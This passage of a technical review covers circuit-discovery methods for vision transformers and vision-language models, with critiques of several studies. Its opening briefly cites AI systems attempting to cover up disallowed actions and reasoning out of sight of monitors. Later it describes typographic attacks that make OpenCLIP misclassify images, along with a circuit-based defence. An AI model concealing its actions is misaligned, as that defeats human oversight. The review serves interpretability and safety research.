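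The difference in tasks may matter even more. Most of these studies use short prompts, matched corrupted versions and answers that can be scored from one or a few tokens. Developers of current systems also need to explain much longer sequences of behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. For behaviour like this, it is much less obvious what the corrupted input should be or which output to measure.

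Lindsey wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is a concern that more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output will catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who helped develop attribution patching and ACDC, co-wrote it.

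In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay's main claim is about neurons, not edges, so even if it is right, researchers would still have to work out which connections between those neurons produce a given behaviour.

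## Adapting edge scoring to images

Vision transformers have attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, as language models do, so the formulas for scoring edges still apply. But a matched corrupted image is much harder to make than a matched corrupted sentence, an image produces many more tokens, and the relevant object can be anywhere in the image.

### From patches to tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of equal squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. It then processes these vectors much as a language model processes tokens, except that every patch can attend to every other patch, not just earlier ones.

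A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and usually answers in text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) describes a common design. An image encoder converts image patches into visual tokens, an optional adapter maps these into the language model's vector space, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text. The language model has the same graph as before, but with many more positions.

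Other VLMs keep the image outside the text sequence. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) studies five models, including one of this kind, Llama-3.2-Vision. Eight of Llama-3.2-Vision's 40 layers use cross-attention, which lets text positions read directly from the image encoder's output. A graph of this model needs extra edges from the image to those layers.

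### Making a matched corrupted image

On the indirect-object task, researchers can corrupt a prompt by changing one name. Images are harder to corrupt cleanly because an object in a photograph usually covers several patches, and removing or replacing it can easily change other things in the image too.

The simplest option is to add noise. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, added random noise to all 577 image vectors in BLIP, an early VLM. They tried noise levels from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because too little noise made restoring the answer trivial and too much made it impossible. Only the last layer of the component that processes the question and the last three layers of the one that generates the answer seemed to matter. Liu and colleagues later added noise with three times the standard deviation of the visual tokens, which reduced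 accuracy to about chance in all five models. But noise this strong removes all the information in the image, so the comparison can't distinguish recognising a dog from seeing anything at all. It also gives the model inputs unlike any it normally receives.

Blanking is more selective because it leaves the prompt and most of the scene unchanged. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, covered an object with the image's average colour and asked a VLM for the object's location. However, the blank area may itself reveal where the object was, which is a drawback when the task is to locate it.

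Another option is to swap in a different image. Nikankin and colleagues pair each prompt with a random one that has a different answer. This keeps both inputs natural, but two random photographs differ in far more than the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips the image horizontally, so that "left" becomes "right", and keeps only pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. Flipping works well, but only for questions about left and right. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids needing a second image by changing only the prompt. This can show how a model selects between information in the image and information learned in training, but it is poorly suited to finding the components that process the image.

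In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) present NOTICE, a method that uses matched pairs of real photographs from existing datasets. The labels of the two photographs differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs show objects in different states or faces with different emotions. The model chooses between two answers, for example whether a person is happy or angry.

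In BLIP, using noise identified only the last MLP layers as important, while using matched pairs also identified the middle ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the matched pairs more reliable, partly because middle layers are important in language models. This is weak evidence, since a VLM could work differently. Stronger evidence is that photographs edited with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, gave results very similar to the matched pairs', although some edits had flaws such as extra fingers.

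The two photographs in a NOTICE pair can still have different backgrounds. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because image encoders recognise objects in many settings. That argument may be good enough for patching whole layers and heads, as they did, but it is weaker for EAP, because background differences could add noise to many edge scores even if they barely affect the answer.

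Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) make the same criticism of NOTICE in *V-SEAM* and edit only the relevant region of the image. They use GPT-4o to propose a change, such as from red to green, one tool to outline the object, and another to repaint it. They checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10%. They also kept only cases where the model answered correctly on the original image and the edit changed its answer. Local edits are probably the closest match to changing one name in a sentence, but checking them takes a lot of work.

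### Blended images

EAP-IG's blended inputs are another problem. An image halfway between a puppy and a goat is a double exposure of both animals, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the blend happens after the image encoder, it may not correspond to any image. Nikankin and colleagues blend the vectors that enter the language model, in five steps.

This problem isn't unique to images, since blended words are also unnatural. It doesn't seem to prevent edge scoring from working, as Nikankin and colleagues still found visual circuits with a faithfulness above 80%. Editing only part of the image should also help, because only that part is blended and the rest stays the same at every step.

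### Many tokens at changing positions

Ordinary EAP adds up an edge's scores over all positions. In a template sentence, each position has a fixed role, so a researcher can check the positions separately. In photographs, the same position may show a dog in one image and sky in the next. Visual information can also be spread across hundreds of tokens, which is why *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patches the whole sequence at once.

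Adding up an edge's scores across patches can cancel out large effects of opposite sign and turn many tiny effects into a large total. For example, an edge that scores +5 at one patch and −4 at another has a total of 1. An edge that scores 0.01 at each of 500 patches has a total of 5, so it ranks higher, although it does almost nothing at any single patch.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* found both problems even in short sentences. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, letting scores with opposite signs cancel across positions changed the list of the top 1% of edges by 17.1%, compared with a 3.9% difference between lists from different samples of the data. Using each edge's largest score instead of its total changed the list by 17.5%. Images have far more positions, so these errors could be larger.

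### Scoring edges between positions

The paper's method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every edge a separate score at each position. The usual EAP formula works only when the sender and receiver are at the same position, so PEAP adds edges for attention between positions.

If $A_{ts}$ is the weight that a head at position $t$ gives to position $s$, the head's output is

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, v_s ,$$

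where $v_s$ is the value at $s$ and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. PEAP changes one part of this calculation, works out the new output $z^*_t$, and estimates the effect on the model's output measure $M$ as

$$(z^*_t - z_t)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_t} .$$

There are three edges for each pair of positions:

- For the value edge, PEAP replaces $v_s$ with its corrupted value $v'_s$. The attention weights stay the same, so the head's output changes by $A_{ts} W_O (v'_s - v_s)$.
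- For the key edge, it replaces the key at $s$ and recomputes the attention weights.
- For the query edge, it replaces the query at $t$, but only where the head matches it with the key at $s$, and again recomputes the weights.

If a head gives a patch an attention weight of 0.01, for example, even a large change in that patch's value vector has little effect through this head. Changing the patch's key could matter much more if it makes the head attend to the patch.

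### Grouping positions by role

Token-level scores are hard to average across prompts of different lengths. PEAP uses a schema to divide each prompt into spans with fixed roles. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, though "Black Plague" has more tokens. The score of an edge between two roles is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over all prompts. To test the circuit, PEAP converts each edge between roles back into all the token-level edges it represents.

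The circuits were much smaller than ordinary ones at similar faithfulness, by orders of magnitude on Greater-Than. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit that needs an edge at one position must include it at every position. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also write the schemas. When it was shown which tokens most affected the studied model's output, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas.

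The roles must appear in the same order in every prompt. Even the indirect-object task had to be split into two datasets, because some prompts name Mary first and others name John first.

PEAP's experiments used only text, and this fixed order would be a serious obstacle for images. An image version would need at least three changes:

- It would need to assign patches to roles, such as the object in question, other objects and the background. Segmentation tools could do this, though some patches would contain parts of two regions.
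- It would have to accept regions that aren't consecutive. If a VLM reads patches row by row, the background comes before, between and after the object's patches.
- It would have to deal with regions of different sizes. When PEAP sums over a region, an object that fills half the image can get a higher score than the same object in the distance.

There would also be many more edges. By PEAP's counting rule, GPT-2 small would have about 91 million edges on a 577-token sequence, roughly 150 times as many as on the short indirect-object prompts. Most would be attention edges between positions, whose number grows with the square of the sequence length.

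Nikankin and colleagues use a simpler grouping, with one part for the image or its text equivalent, one for the question, and one for the last token, where the model answers. They treat a component as separate at each position, and the visual circuits needed 15% of these components on average, compared with 7% for the text circuits. They attribute the difference to images having more tokens. To compare the two kinds of circuit, they had to ignore positions within the first part, because individual words don't correspond to individual patches.

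### Vi-CD: one circuit for each class

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Seeing Through Circuits* by choosing a simpler task. Their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), adapts ACDC to vision transformers and finds the edges that a model needs to recognise one class, such as zebras. They tested it on ViT-B, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and on OpenCLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names.

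**The graph.** All the heads in an attention block share a single input node, but each head sends its output separately. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 edges by the counting rule used for GPT-2 small, compared with 32,491 in the usual graph. The smaller graph makes an exact search practical, but it can't show which head in a block uses a signal, or whether the signal affects the head's queries, keys or values. The edges also aren't specific to a position, so each edge is in the circuit either for every patch or for none.

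Vi-CD takes its corrupted images from ForAug, a dataset that cuts the main object out of ImageNet photographs and fills the gap with plausible background. The original background is the same in both images, so edges that carry only background information show no difference, and the circuit should reflect the object. For the same reason, Vi-CD can't show whether a model recognises zebras partly by the savannah behind them.

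For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 images that the model classifies correctly. It then prunes edges as ACDC does, but measures the loss from each removal by the target logit difference, which seems to be the change in the correct class's score. The thresholds vary by class, from 0.0164 to 0.0715 in ViT-B and from 0.000457 to 0.001 in OpenCLIP. Żukowska and colleagues chose these thresholds to remove as many edges as possible while keeping over 80% of performance.

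They prefer the class score to KL divergence partly because most image classifiers have no fixed vocabulary of tokens. A better reason is that the class score relates directly to the task. The lack of a token vocabulary is a weak reason here because ImageNet has a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

### How faithful and how small

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random edge removal on the same graph. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy on images of its class. In ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits were almost perfectly accurate with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP was little better than random removal. The pattern was similar in OpenCLIP. EAP-IG did about equally well with 3, 5 or 10 steps and always beat EAP, which is further evidence that blended images do not make the method unusable.

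This gap between exact search and gradient estimates is much larger than most language-model studies have found. It may not hold for finer graphs, where each edge carries less information and exact search takes far longer.

The accuracy figures could also be misleading, because a circuit that favoured "zebra" for any image would score perfectly on images of zebras. A search that protects the zebra score could push a circuit towards this behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues have a better test, in which they merge the circuits for two classes and test whether the merged circuit can tell the classes apart. They report that merged circuits can do this without further training, which suggests that the circuits respond to what is in the image.

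Circuits for similar classes shared more edges. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped most with those for other dogs, and the circuit for revolvers with those for rifles. Repeated searches for the same class, each with different images, gave circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues take the incomplete overlap as a sign that the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class. Sampling noise probably explains some of the difference between circuits, because the overlap kept rising as they increased the number of images from 8 to 128.

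### Using the circuits to block attacks

Żukowska and colleagues then used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which text on an image makes the model misclassify it. For example, writing "orange" on a photograph can make the model classify the photograph as an orange. To find the circuit for such an attack, they used the image with text as the clean input and the same image without text as the corrupted input.

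For each component in the circuit, they computed the average difference $v$ between its activations with and without the text, after scaling the activations to length 1. When the model processes a new image, they change the component's output $h$ at each patch to

$$h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This removes some of the output that points in the direction of the text, and leaves the output alone if it points the other way. The table gives averages over 13 words that worked well as attacks.

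| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Text around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Attack success fell by more than 90% partly because these results use the steering strength at which it had fallen by 90%. The more informative result is that accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, except when the text was around the border. Steering the same number of edges from outside the circuit reduced attack success only once the model's overall performance had begun to collapse. The circuits therefore seem to identify where the text has its effect.

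The evidence from a second test is weaker. The RoCOCO benchmark inserts words such as weapon names into captions and measures how often a model wrongly matches these captions to harmless images. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this rate from 11.7% to about 5%, with little change in normal retrieval. But steering random edges reduced it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

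## What circuit studies of vision-language models have found

Most circuit studies of VLMs score nodes (such as attention heads) or learned features, rather than the edges between components. Learned features are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. These studies can show which parts of a model matter for a visual task, but many don't show how those parts connect.

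### The same task as text and as an image

VLMs often answer more accurately when they get information as text than when they get it as an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing circuits for five tasks, each with a text version and an image version:

- counting objects of one kind, in a list of words or in a picture;
- calculating with two numbers, either typed or shown in an image;
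- giving the colour of an object from its place in a row;
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, from a name or a photograph;
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a caption or a picture.

The study tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Text gave higher accuracy than images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The largest gap was in Pixtral's factual recall, which was 83.4% accurate from names and 45.0% from photographs. The two exceptions were also in Pixtral, which counted and ordered objects more accurately from images.

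Nikankin and colleagues scored nodes with the node version of EAP-IG. Each node is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. For each version of a task, they kept the smallest set of top-scoring nodes with a faithfulness above 80%.

One study compared the text and image circuits separately at the positions of the image (or equivalent text), the question and the last token. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, rescaled so that 0 is the overlap of two random circuits of the same sizes. On average, the circuits shared only 18% of their components.

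| Part of the circuit | Overlap | Effect of swapping this part between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Image or equivalent text | About 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of a random replacement |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Last token | 38% | Little change |

The swaps in the last column replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit, or vice versa, and faithfulness was then measured again. The parts that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable, even though the two circuits used mostly different components for them, but the parts that process the image or its text equivalent were not.

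The swaps are better evidence than the overlap figures. Nikankin and colleagues compared the overlap between text and image circuits with the overlap between random circuits, but not with the overlap between two image circuits found from different prompts. Li and Subramani found that a task's important neurons rarely recur from one prompt to the next, so some of the difference between the text and image circuits may be sampling noise. A swap tests behaviour directly, so it can show that two sets of components do the same job even if they overlap little.

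### Moving later image activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the activations of image tokens become more similar to those of the equivalent text as they pass through the layers. They suggest that this happens too late to help much, because later positions have already read from the image tokens by then.

They tested this idea with back-patching. They ran the model once and recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer. They then ran it again and put those activations into an earlier layer, so that the layers in between processed a more text-like version of the image.

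Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen's factual recall to 17.8 points for Pixtral's sentiment analysis. Without the Pixtral sentiment result, the average gain would be about 3.7 points. On 3,000 ordinary questions about images, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points, depending on the model.

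These gains are probably somewhat inflated because Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best pair of layers for each model and task. In a model with 28 layers, their search range includes nearly 600 combinations of layers and window sizes. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though. Back-patching text prompts in the same way gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, and repeating the procedure on images usually lowered accuracy.

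### Components behind hallucinated objects

Liu and colleagues also score nodes, but larger ones. They treat the whole attention block in each layer as one node and the MLP as another. They asked five VLMs about objects that were missing from a picture but often appear with the objects in it. The models wrongly said the missing object was there 13% to 16% of the time.

Liu and colleagues added noise to the image, restored one component at a time to its clean value, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. In each model, 26 to 48 components had clearly different effects depending on whether the model had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues assigned those with larger effects on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with larger effects on hallucinations to a "hallucination pathway". Each pathway is a set of nodes, and they didn't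 test the connections between the nodes.

On average, restoring a whole pathway had only 32% of the total effect of restoring its components separately. Liu and colleagues conclude that the components carry overlapping information. However, they computed that total from the absolute values of the separate effects, so cancellation could explain part of the shortfall. If one component has an effect of +1 and another −0.5, restoring both gives 0.5, a third of the total of 1.5, even if they share no information.

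When the models hallucinated, the grounding components also pushed them towards the wrong answer. This is partly expected, because restoring a clean activation tends to move a model back towards its original answer, which was wrong in these cases.

Their intervention provides stronger evidence. Scaling down the outputs of the hallucination components reduced hallucinations by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They chose the scaling factor using 100 examples and tested it on 400 others. The same components also affected hallucinated relations between objects, but not hallucinated attributes such as colour.

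### EAP on a partly hidden object

Juanico scored edges in Qwen3-VL-4B on a task where the model must locate a named object in a photograph by writing the coordinates of a box around it. In the corrupted photograph, a blank patch covered 40% of the object's box.

The output measure was unusual. Instead of a logit difference, Juanico measured how far the patch moved the model's final hidden state while it wrote the box:

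$$J(S) = \sum_t \big\| P_S\,(h_t^{\text{clean}} - h_t^{\text{occluded}}) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state at output position $t$, and $P_S$ keeps half of the state's 2,560 dimensions. Like the KL divergence, this distance has a gradient of zero on the clean run, but Juanico took the gradient on the occluded run, where it isn't zero.

Juanico ranked the edges three times, once using the 1,280 dimensions that contribute most to the coordinate tokens, once using the other 1,280, and once using a random half of the dimensions. Juanico then set the top edges in each ranking to zero on 300 new examples. The table shows how much recall fell. Recall is the proportion of objects for which the model's box matched the true one closely enough.

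| Edges removed | Ranked for coordinates | Ranked for the other half | Ranked for a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 0.097 | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| Extra loss from 100 to 200 | 0.063 | 0.163 | 0.134 |

Juanico infers that the highest-ranked coordinate edges do matter for locating the object, but that the model also depends on many edges that a ranking based on coordinates leaves out. Consistent with this, the MLP edges ranked for coordinates were concentrated in the last layer, while the other rankings put more weight on slightly earlier layers.

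The results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. When 200 edges were removed, the coordinate ranking lost about 21 to 29 fewer objects out of 300 than the other rankings did. At 100 edges, the difference was only one or two objects, and at ten edges the coordinate ranking did the least damage. The study didn't test removing random edges, so it doesn't show how much better any of the rankings is than chance. The rankings themselves are also uncertain, because only 27 of the 100 candidate images were usable for scoring.

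A separate experiment further supports the idea that writing coordinates and recovering a hidden object depend on different information. Juanico covered the whole object and then restored some dimensions of the final hidden state to their clean values. Restoring the top 500 coordinate dimensions recovered 10.6% of the lost performance, compared with 8.8% for 500 random ones. Restoring half of all dimensions recovered about 77% when they were chosen by the coordinate ranking and 74% when they were chosen at random, so by that point the number of dimensions mattered far more than which ones were restored.

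### Attribution graphs: edges between learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes instead. To find these features, researchers train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP but has only a few active units at a time. For an MLP input $x$, the transcoder computes

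$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is one feature. Its encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. Because the transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, the graph also includes an error node for the difference between their outputs.

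The method then fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt being studied. With these fixed, each feature affects the inputs of later features linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^\top J\, e_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $J$ describes how the fixed network carries a signal from one to the other. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of $(1, 0.5)$, $t$ has an encoder vector of $(0.4, -0.2)$, and the signal passes straight along the residual stream. The edge is then

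$$2 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.6 .$$

Unlike EAP, this calculation needs no corrupted prompt. It measures a feature's contribution relative to when the feature is inactive, so it doesn't automatically isolate what is specific to a task. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. Relevance patching has the same limitation.

### The first attribution graphs in a VLM

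In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, with 163,840 features per layer and 48 active at a time. To interpret a feature, they looked at the texts and images that activated it most. They then grouped similar features by hand to turn each graph into a simpler circuit.

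Their clearest experiment used pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the middle-layer features carry the planet's identity, at least in this example.

Other graphs suggested how the model uses visual associations. The image of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although it showed none. An image of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for the Pacific coast, where sea otters live. Features that combined a visual concept with its meaning appeared mainly from about layer 20 onward.

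Yang and colleagues also studied the model's response to an image of a six-fingered hand, which it described as having five fingers. They found a route from the image to the answer through features for hands and the number five, but no feature for six. They suggest that the image encoder may not have represented the extra finger well enough, or that the model ignored it.

Their account of simple addition in an image is less settled. They found visual features for the resulting number and suggest that the model does part of the calculation visually, but they also found later features for mathematical operations that could do the addition. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a feature helps compute an answer or just represents it.

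These examples show that attribution graphs can produce useful hypotheses about a VLM, but they don't establish how often those hypotheses are right. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results qualitatively. They don't report a faithfulness score, so their circuits can't be compared with those from EAP or ACDC. They also acknowledge that they studied only one model, that the circuits took a lot of manual work, and that the graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features.

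Computing time is another obstacle. One graph took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 GPU-hours. For text models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds to a minute or two per graph, even for a model with 14 billion parameters.

### Testing the features further

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues also scored learned features in Gemma-3-4B (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They used transcoders to find the parts of an image that mattered most for a word in its caption. In their examples, removing these parts reduced the word's probability more than removing the parts chosen using sparse autoencoders.

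They also paired images with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring parts of the image then had almost no effect. This is a weak test of the scores, because removing any part of an irrelevant image should have little effect. Better evidence for the scores is that the graphs for these questions had very few connections from the image to the answer.

Damianos and colleagues then tried to predict hallucinations from five properties of the graph, including how far apart connected tokens were and how evenly activation was spread across features. On 150 answers, their classifier had an AUC of 0.68, a modest signal that may not come from hallucination itself. For example, connected tokens were closer together in hallucinated answers, but that distance could also depend on the length of the question or answer.

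*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses attribution patching to estimate each attention head's effect on a single learned visual feature, which serves as the output measure. For spatial relations such as "on top of", a small group of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for text-to-image models and compares learned features chosen from the graph with features chosen only because they were active at the same time. The graph's features were better at correcting a model's default colour for an object, but in one model they still destroyed a third of the objects.

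### Do visual heads do better than random heads?

Many VLM studies identify "visual heads" by how much they attend to the part of the image that a question is about. These scores rank nodes and don't measure their effect on the output. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested whether models need these heads.

Kadir and Sonntag obtained 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by varying the images, the type of question, and the positions from which they measured attention. A median of 84 heads stayed the same when only the images changed, compared with 55 when the type of question changed and 49 when the positions changed. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

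One study tested whether a vision-language model needed a particular set of attention heads by stopping those heads from attending to the image during multiple-choice questions about photographs. It measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall when the photograph was unrelated to the options. For comparison, it used random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

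The two sets of heads that had the largest effect came from asking the model to find an object and measuring attention from the words of the question. Blocking them reduced the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets for each had an average effect close to zero. None of the sets based on attention from the last token had a larger effect than its random controls. Blocking the 100 heads that attended most to images also had no effect, so a head's attention to images is a poor sign that the model needs that head.

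Steering gave a very different result. Kadir and Sonntag showed the model a grid of four photographs and forced the heads to attend to one of them. They then compared the right answer's probability when the heads attended to the correct photograph and to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads did significantly better than its random controls. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing with only one random set, as two earlier studies did, could make almost any set of heads look good or bad.

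These steering results apply only to one very strong setting. A small test suggested that some of the sets might differ from random ones under weaker steering. The blocking results are more convincing, especially since Kadir and Sonntag repeated them on other models.

Blocking also gives some information about routes. Kadir and Sonntag found an effect of 0.140 when they blocked the heads only at the question and answer options, but no effect when they blocked them only at the last token. This fits a result from *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, which patched groups of tokens in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Patching the text tokens in the middle layers often changed which object the model named when the prompt listed possible answers, but never when the question was open. A circuit found with multiple-choice questions may therefore miss the route that the same model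 uses for open ones.

### How robot models use instructions

Vision-language-action models add a module that turns images and instructions into robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* studies two of them, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. It scores the attention output of whole layers in the movement module, so it doesn't produce a circuit of edges.

The study used 10,000 steps from recorded robot tasks and changed only the instruction. It replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or removed the instruction entirely. Reversing directions or removing the instruction strongly affected both models, while synonyms and general terms had much less effect. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This suggests the models may infer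 the object from the scene, which would be easy in tasks with simple layouts and fixed instructions.

The effects were concentrated in the early layers of GR00T, while in $\pi_{0.5}$ they also appeared in some later layers. The study compared every movement with the original demonstration, even after reversing the instruction, so it shows that language influences the movement but not that the models follow the changed instruction.

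The mismatch between gradient estimates and exact patching in $\pi_{0.5}$ was worst for reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave strongly negative effects. Leaving out the reversed directions only raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, so those directions don't explain most of the disagreement. The study didn't test whether averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, would improve the estimates.

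### What has carried over from language models

The language half of a VLM is an ordinary transformer, so text-only methods need little change. For example, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses path patching to score the direct edges from attention heads to the output. It gives its VLMs only text, so its results provide little evidence about how VLMs process images.

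Node scoring with integrated gradients is the best-supported method for tasks with images. Nikankin and colleagues used it to find faithful circuits in three models and five tasks. There is much less evidence for edge scoring. Juanico's study tested what happens when the top edges are missing, but not whether those edges alone are enough to do the task. None of these studies reports a set of edges that is enough to do a visual task while the VLM's other edges carry corrupted signals.

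It is therefore unclear whether EAP-IG finds better edge circuits than EAP in VLMs, or how much worse either would do than an exact search like ACDC. Vi-CD found a large gap between exact search and gradient estimates in image classifiers, and the results for $\pi_{0.5}$ are another reason not to assume the estimates are accurate. Patching a sample of edges exactly would be a first check that takes little compute. These studies also haven't tested whether repeated searches find the same edges, or used VLMs with known circuits to check the results.

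Another gap is that Nikankin and colleagues, Juanico, and Yang and colleagues all trace circuits only in the language model, starting from the image encoder's output. In the case of the six-fingered hand, the error may have happened inside the encoder, and a graph that starts from the encoder's output can't show where.
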